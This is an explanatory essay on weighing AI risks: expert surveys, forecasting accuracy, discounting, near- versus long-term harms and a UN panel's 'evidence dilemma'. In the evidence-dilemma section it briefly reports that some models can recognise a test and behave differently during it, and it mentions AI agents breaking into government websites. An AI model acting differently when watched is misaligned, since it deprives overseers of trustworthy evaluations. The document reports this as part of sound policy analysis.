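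About 42% of respondents thought AI would begin to do significant harm to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, a higher share than chose that period for any other risk. By contrast, 84% thought misinformation and disinformation were already doing such harm.

Respondents also rated how well international institutions could identify each risk, make it less likely and limit the damage. AI's average score was 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the overall average of 4.3. The gap was widest for identifying dangers before they became serious. Each person answered these questions for only five randomly chosen risks, so no more than about 200 people on average rated each one. A difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence that institutions are less prepared for AI than for most other risks.

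The United Nations has promised a second edition by December 2026. It could show whether people's views have changed since early 2024, though a change in views would not by itself mean that the risk had changed.

The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate the severity of 33 risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation, which AI can make worse, came second over two years and fourth over ten.

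### Why the surveys disagree

The four surveys differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| Survey | Panel | Horizon | What people rated | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | 5 years | Chance of each level of harm | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe |
| Favaro and colleagues | 30 security experts | To 2040 | Effects on stability and humanitarian principles | Three of four military uses weakened all three measures |
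| United Nations | 1,111 people from many fields | To 2050 | Likelihood and severity | 17th of 28 |
| World Economic Forum | More than 1,300 experts and leaders | 2 and 10 years | Severity | 30th and 5th of 33 |

People who study AI risks may see dangers that others miss, but they may also have chosen the subject because they were already worried. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, different groups answered the same questions, which gives an idea of how much the choice of panel matters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That was about eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

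The wording of a survey can change how a risk ranks. The United Nations defined the negative outcomes of AI to include inequality and misinformation, but also listed them as separate risks, with inequality ranking fifth and misinformation third. This may have made AI look less important, as can happen when officials split one entry on a risk matrix into several.

Estimates also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below their own panel's figures. But those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The same person could reasonably give a 15% chance to a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance to 800 million deaths.

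A rank also doesn't show the size of a risk. AI could rank 17th of 28 and still have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if respondents considered 16 other risks worse. The dates of the surveys may matter too, since the UN's respondents answered more than a year before the Delphi panel, and AI improved a great deal in between. Repeated answers to the same question would be a better guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous than ranks from different surveys.

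### How accurate experts have been

Experts are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared 284 experts' predictions about politics and economics with what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

Some technology forecasts have done better. Favaro and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Kott and Perconti, which found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, but more accurate for technologies with physical effects than for those that process information. Favaro and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Sotala, who found that experts had a poor record of predicting progress in AI.

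Recent forecasts about AI have been both too low and too high. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. But forecasters expected AI to help far more novices complete laboratory work than it did in the trial by Hong's team.

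In these two cases, forecasters underestimated what AI could do on a test and overestimated how much it would help untrained people with practical work. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be cautious about estimates of harm based only on an AI's abilities.

The tournament's organisers later found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions whose answers were known by then, which gives little guidance on which group's forecasts for 2100 to believe.

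The Delphi estimates will be hard to check even in 2030. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 15%. Five years without one would then be evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. But Saeri and colleagues think the risks are probably linked, since one war or financial crisis could trigger several of them. If so, five years without a catastrophe would be more likely, and would be weaker evidence about the panel's accuracy. Governments might also adopt new protections, in which case nobody could observe what would have happened under business as usual.

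The researchers describe their panel's estimates as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those on forecasting platforms. That is close enough to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, but not a 10% chance from a 1% chance. A government deciding which of two risks gets more money should not rely on a difference between 11% and 12%.

Testing experts before relying on their estimates could help. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which researchers include some questions whose answers they know but the experts do not, then give more weight to experts whose answers are precise and well calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that this improved on equal weighting in most of the 33 studies they examined. The method is less certain to help with unprecedented harms, because experts who do well on the test questions may not be good at predicting such harms.

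Researchers can also ask narrower questions with earlier deadlines, such as how many growths a hospital's doctors will miss on a day in 2028 when they work without AI. The results of several dozen such questions would give researchers some evidence of whose judgments about slow damage deserve more weight.

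## Weighing long-term damage against near-term threats

How people rank AI among the world's risks depends on how far ahead they look. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey, for example, ranked it much higher over ten years than over two. A government's priorities depend on the same thing when it has to choose between preventing harm now and preventing harm in 2050. Better data would help it estimate how likely each harm is, but how much weight to give the people of 2050 is a moral question.

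### What "near-term" and "long-term" can mean

People who argue about near-term and long-term risks often mean different things by the words. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separated four dimensions that researchers tend to run together:

- capabilities, whether the concern is today's AI or much more advanced systems;
- impacts, whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future;
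- certainty, whether people understand the problem well or are speculating;
- extremity, how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and a harm can be at the near end of one scale and the far end of another.

| Harm | AI needed | When people suffer | Evidence | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital | Today's, or none | Within days | Good | Hundreds of patients |
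| Doctors lose the ability to work without AI | Today's | Mostly after senior doctors retire | Mixed | Patients across a country |
| Engineered outbreak | Today's or more advanced | Suddenly, in any year | Little direct evidence | Millions of deaths |
| People permanently lose influence over society | Much more advanced | Over decades | Speculative | Everyone |

The loss of doctors' skills does not fit the near-term or the long-term label, because it may be starting in hospitals now but would matter most in the 2040s. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers neglect such cases when they sort everything into these two groups. They asked, for example, whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make inequality permanent, and how products that collect large amounts of data are changing what people expect to keep private. They also thought researchers paid too little attention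 to effects 5 to 10 years away.

The two labels also cause misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was not a threat, because few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never claimed it was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet, which a survey about dates couldn't settle.

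### How the time horizon changes a ranking

Suppose a benefits office has an old computer system with a 3% chance of serious failure each year until engineers replace it in five years. A second threat has a 1% chance of happening each year, with no end date. Over five years, the old system has about a 14% chance of failing, and the second threat has about a 5% chance of happening. Over 50 years, the chance for the old system is still 14%, but the chance for the second threat rises to about 39%. An official who looks five years ahead will put the computer system first, and one who looks 50 years ahead will put it second, even if they agree on every yearly probability.

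The 39% depends on the yearly risk staying at 1% for 50 years, which is a strong assumption. If better defences halved the yearly risk after ten years, the chance over 50 years would be about 26%. Long-term estimates therefore need to forecast how people will respond as well as the threat itself.

### How the discount rate changes it

Economists usually give a future cost less weight than the same cost today. With a yearly discount rate of r, the weight of a harm t years away is:

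**Present value = future harm ÷ (1 + r)^t**

At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, a harm of 1,000 units in 50 years counts as about 179 units today, less than half as much as a harm of 400 units this year. At 1%, the future harm counts as about 608 units, clearly more than the present one.

Analysts discount for several reasons, which they often combine in one number. One reason is that a war or a new technology might make the expected harm irrelevant before it arrives. If there is a 1% chance of that each year, the harm has about a 61% chance of still mattering in 50 years, so a harm of 1,000 counts as about 605. This adjusts for probability and doesn't treat anyone's suffering as less important. An analyst who has already included that chance in the estimate of harm shouldn't count it again in the discount rate.

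Economic growth is another reason to give future losses less weight. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 50 years will be about 2.7 times as rich, and losing £1,000 will hurt them less. On the common assumption that a pound matters half as much to someone with twice the income, their loss is equivalent to losing about £372 today.

This argument applies to financial losses but not to deaths or torture, which are no less terrible in a rich country. It also holds only if growth reaches the people who suffer the harm. If AI leaves a group of workers 1% poorer every year, they will have about 61% of their present income after 50 years, and losing £1,000 will hurt them more than it would now.

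The most controversial reason for discounting future harm is pure time preference, which means giving people's wellbeing less weight simply because they live later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that this was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Even at 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 144 deaths in 500 years. Defenders reply that people owe more to those close to them, including those close in time, and that without such a preference the present generation might have to make unlimited sacrifices for its descendants.

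The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising policies, attributes 2 points of its standard 3.5% discount rate to economic growth, 1 point to the risk of catastrophe and only 0.5 to pure time preference. For risks to life and health, it removes the growth element, leaving a rate of 1.5%, at which a harm of 1,000 in 50 years counts as 475 today. Human security is mostly about lives, health and rights, so analysts who apply the standard rate to everything will undervalue later harm by the Treasury's own reasoning.

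Analysts also don't have to agree on one discount rate before they can act. If 1% and 3.5% seem equally plausible, the average weight of the harm is about 394. A single rate of about 1.9% would give the same figure. That rate is below the 2.25% midpoint, and the gap widens over longer periods because the lower rate accounts for more and more of the total.

### How reversibility changes it

Delay does less harm when the damage is easy to repair later. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to spend £5 million over the next five years on keeping its doctors in practice without AI. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that they will lose much of their skill. By then, the colleagues who could retrain them will have retired, and rebuilding the expertise would cost £60 million. The expected cost of waiting is 20% of £60 million, or £12 million, so the hospital should spend the £5 million now, even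 though there is an 80% chance that it will prove unnecessary.

If the senior doctors were staying and retraining cost only £15 million, the expected cost of waiting would be £3 million, and the hospital should save its money until it knew more. The probability is 20% in both cases, but only in this one can the hospital still correct its mistake cheaply. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about the environment in 1974, showing that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open until better information arrives.

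Some AI decisions are similarly hard to undo. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it, but can still publish it after a six-month delay for testing.

Early action can be irreversible too. A surveillance law passed to prevent an attack may outlast the danger, and patients may die because a ministry delayed a useful medical tool. A fair comparison has to include the choices that each option rules out.

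### Reasons to put present harms first

Many people feel a stronger duty to help a victim they can identify. When criminals disabled Synnovis's computers in 2024, London hospitals could list the patients whose appointments they postponed, but nobody can identify the patients who will suffer in 2050 because their doctors never learned to work without AI.

But most of those patients have already been born. A child who is five in 2026 will be 29 in 2050. Vaccination programmes also save people whom nobody can name, and few taxpayers object to the programmes for that reason.

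A better argument for putting near-term threats first is that we can learn sooner whether our efforts work. A health service can install backup systems at half of its hospitals and find out within a year whether patients miss fewer treatments. If the systems don't help, it can spend the money on something else. A programme to preserve people's political influence in 2060 could be useless for decades before anyone noticed.

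Evidence accumulates for harms that are easy to count, so a ministry that pays only for well-tested remedies will tend to favour work on computer failures over work on loneliness or lost trust, whatever their true importance. But some long-term measures can be tested early. A hospital can check next year whether junior doctors who train without AI find more growths, even if most of the benefit comes much later.

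Long-range forecasts are also often wrong. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody had set foot on the planet. The comparison looks dated now that AI agents have broken into government websites, but it is still reasonable to doubt that early work achieves anything when nobody understands what causes a harm.

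Uncertainty about long-term harms is a weak reason to treat them as unlikely, because forecasts can err in either direction. If an expert estimates a risk at 10%, but it could just as easily be 1% or 30%, the average of those two figures is 15.5%, so accounting for uncertainty raises the estimate. Uncertainty also makes flexible measures more attractive than expensive ones that work only if a particular forecast is right.

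### Reasons to put later harms first

Small losses can add up to more than a disaster if they last. Suppose AI lowers the life satisfaction of a million people by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale for 50 years, a total loss of 5 million points. Suppose a cyberattack lowers the satisfaction of a million people by 2 points for one year, a loss of 2 million. The slow harm would rarely be in the news, but it is two and a half times as large.

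That total depends on the harm persisting. If people adapt and the yearly loss shrinks by a tenth each year, the total is about 1 million points, half the loss from the cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that societies adapt therefore matters even to someone who gives future people full weight. A measure that prioritises the worst-off would also favour stopping the cyberattack, because each victim loses so much.

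Supporters of long-term priority add that some future losses would be permanent. This is a good reason to act early when they can name the step that people couldn't undo, such as the retirement of the last teachers. It is a weaker reason to favor the future over the present in general, because present harm can also be permanent, as when a woman dies because ransomware delayed her treatment.

Long-term harms may also be neglected. Few ministers stay in office long enough to get credit for preventing a disaster in 2050, and some of the people it would affect can't vote yet. The first million pounds spent on a neglected problem may do more good than the hundredth million spent on a familiar one. But a problem may attract little money because nobody knows how to solve it. Many present harms are neglected too, including medical mistranslations into languages that large companies barely support.

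Even with perfect forecasts, people would still disagree about how to weigh long-term damage against near-term threats. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some people believe they have a special obligation to those alive today, while others believe the worst-off should come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first might work on global inequality however quickly AI advances.

### Who chooses the future worth protecting

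The argument from scale becomes far more extreme when it includes everyone who might ever live. One estimate, which its author considered low, is that 10 million billion people could still be born even if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average, 10 billion lives, more than the world's present population. On this reasoning, a tiny and uncertain reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than saving everyone alive from some other disaster.

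In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the part of existential risk research that relies on such arguments, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". In their account, it combines the beliefs that the best future contains as much total wellbeing as possible, that technologically enhanced successors to humans could have more valuable lives than ours, and that protecting this future is an overwhelming duty. The approach therefore counts the loss of that future as an existential catastrophe, which could include a billion years of peaceful and fair life on Earth without major technological progress.

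Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The belief that people should maximise total wellbeing is a narrower version of that view. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object that a small group, which gets much of its funding from very rich people, has a large say in which risks all of humanity takes.

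They also distrust calculations that multiply a guessed probability by an enormous number, because the result looks scientific but depends almost entirely on the guess. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a stranger who promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but by this calculation you should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers require a danger to meet a minimum standard of plausibility before giving it serious attention.

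Cremer and Kemp's most practical warning is about response risk, the harm that protective measures can do. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers. The US adopted the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They cite research in which natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That association can't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it does undermine the assumption that drastic measures must at least save lives.

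This criticism is much weaker against long-term human security as UNDP and Pauwels describe it. Protecting people's work, health and rights over the next 50 years doesn't require anyone to count trillions of unborn people or to prefer enhanced humans to ordinary ones. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. They propose letting more people deliberate about which risks to take, but this could fail to protect future generations because everyone taking part would belong to the present one. Citizens' assemblies could reduce the problem by asking some members to argue on behalf of people in 2075, though nobody can check how well those members represent future people.

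Where harm occurs matters as well as when. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries that treat existential risk as the most important danger can overlook people in the global South whom AI already harms, for example through misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before today's language models. It also argues that focusing on immediate harms would not be enough, because existing accounts of those harms also describe the global South poorly. A list of urgent problems written by officials in London may miss mobile payment fraud in East Africa just as easily as a list of distant ones.

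Poorer countries have few chances to correct this. According to the United Nations panel, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The Delphi panel that rated AI risks in 2025 was also mostly European and North American.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to find 47,731 descriptions of harm from AI in 16,312 news articles from 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. All the articles were in English, so they are a poor guide to what most people in many of those countries read. But they suggest that talk of extinction had not crowded other harms out of the English-language press by October 2024.

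### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

In June 2023 *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes such dismissals, notes that existential risk had recently come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In 2024 a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, but it would not rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

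*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports three online experiments on whether such warnings distract the public. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

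The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the warnings also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares the ratings of people who read the warnings with those of the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Measured again in June 2024 |
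|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests that existential threats distract people from immediate harms. In May 2024, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment, a month later, did not replicate it. Of the six differences, only the first, an increase of 0.18, remained clearly significant after the adjustment. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

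This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it can't show what years of such headlines would do. Another limitation is that the main measures were ratings, which don't force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 8 out of 10, but money a minister spends on one isn't available for the other.

Suppose a regulator has 100 investigators who handle 500 complaints of unfair treatment by AI each year. After a summit on catastrophic risk, the government moves 20 of them to testing advanced models, and the remaining 80 handle only 400 complaints. The public may be as worried about unfair treatment as before, so a survey would find no distraction, but 100 people a year lose their chance of a remedy. If parliament had instead paid for 20 extra investigators to test the models, the regulator could still have handled all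 500 complaints. To settle whether attention to catastrophic risk takes resources from present harms, researchers would need to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and estimate how the government would otherwise have used them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the same experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

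Concern may also fail to produce political pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner who cares mainly about long-term damage might therefore do better to start with the jobs people could lose this year. But people who respond to such a message may not go on to support long-term measures.

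### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence would make these choices easier, but governments may not be able to wait for it. In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

The General Assembly established the panel in 2025. Its 40 members don't recommend policies, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. Overall, they conclude that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Developers know much more about their systems than governments do, and choose much of the test data that officials see. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Products also spread before researchers can study them, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

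Slow harms make the dilemma worse, because small surveys take years to detect them. Suppose the share of people who lack a decent livelihood rises by half a percentage point a year, and a government needs seven years to notice and three more to pass a law. The share will have risen by 5 percentage points by the time the law passes. A survey large enough to reveal the trend in about two years would halve that rise, to about 2.5 points, with the same law.

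The panel says that research on how AI affects individuals provides snapshots, such as case studies and usage figures, but not the cumulative effect on trust or public life. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and reports that they rarely include any measure of whether they work. A government could therefore act early and not know whether it had helped.

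At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is reasonable advice about collecting evidence but less helpful for deciding what to restrict, because delaying the use of AI also harms people. The panel describes a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme saved thousands from preventable blindness, partly because an existing network of clinics made sure patients got treatment.

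Agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives can reduce the dilemma. In some places, food aid agencies already decide in advance that if a drought forecast passes a certain level, families will receive cash before the harvest fails. The panel cites evidence from 12 countries that such early responses can improve diets and reduce the number of skipped meals.

A health ministry could do the same for doctors' skills. It could announce now that if doctors working without AI miss a fifth more growths than they did in 2026, every hospital must set aside days for unaided practice. Officials would not have to argue about the threshold during a crisis, and hospitals would know what to expect. Triggers are harder to set for AI than for drought, because drought forecasters have long weather records to learn from, and nobody can set a trigger for a harm they haven't thought of.

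The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests more independent testing, as for medicines and aircraft, and continued monitoring after a system's release, including reports of incidents. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Prompt reports are useful against both near-term threats and long-term damage. If OpenAI had told Australia about the Medicare breach within a day, officials could have repaired the portal almost three months sooner. Several hundred such reports would also show whether agents were becoming harder to control. The panel's own assessments will help to build this record. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

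Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give another reason to look for measures that address both near-term and long-term threats. If present harms make later catastrophes more likely, reducing them protects people both now and later. But a measure with two purposes might serve each of them badly, so officials need to compare it with measures designed for only one.

### Three measures for the same money

Suppose a health ministry has £10 million to spend on one of three measures (all numbers here are invented). Backup computers would prevent 100 missed treatments a year for five years and then be obsolete. Training junior doctors to work without AI would bring no benefit for 20 years, because their senior colleagues can still cover for them, but would then prevent 100 missed treatments a year for 30 years. Regular drills without computers or AI would prevent 40 missed treatments a year for all 50 years.

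| Missed treatments prevented | Backup computers | Training juniors | Regular drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 years | 500 | 0 | 200 |
| Over 50 years, no discounting | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Over 50 years, discounted at 1% | 485 | 2,115 | 1,568 |
| Over 50 years, discounted at 3.5% | 452 | 924 | 938 |

The backup computers are best over five years, and the training is best over 50 years with a low discount rate or none. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the drills are ahead of the training, but the difference is too small to matter. That rate includes an allowance for economic growth, which makes little sense here because a patient who misses a treatment in 2060 will be just as ill even if the country is richer. The drills never come last, so they are attractive to a ministry whose members can't agree on a horizon or a rate.

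Uncertainty about whether doctors will lose their skills strengthens the case for the drills. In the Norwegian trial, doctors kept their skills fairly well after using AI, so the training may prove unnecessary. If there is only a 50% chance that it is needed, its expected benefit over 50 years falls from 3,000 treatments to 1,500. The drills' expected benefit falls less, because they also help when computers fail for ordinary reasons. If 30 of the 40 treatments they save each year come from such failures and only 10 depend on doctors losing their skills, their expected benefit is 35 a year. That is 1,750 over 50 years, which is more than the training's 1,500.

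The ministry could fund two measures with £20 million, but it shouldn't add their benefits together. Drills and training both preserve doctors' skills, and drills and backup computers both help during a computer failure, so either pair would prevent fewer missed treatments than the sum of its figures in the table. Backup computers and training overlap least. Together they would prevent about 3,500 missed treatments over 50 years, including 500 in the first five.

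The ministry can buy backup computers in any year, but it can start the training only while some doctors still know how to work without AI. If most of those doctors will retire within ten years, the ministry could choose the drills now and pay a few of them to keep teaching. That would cost much less than the full programme, and the ministry could expand the training if doctors working without AI began to miss more growths.
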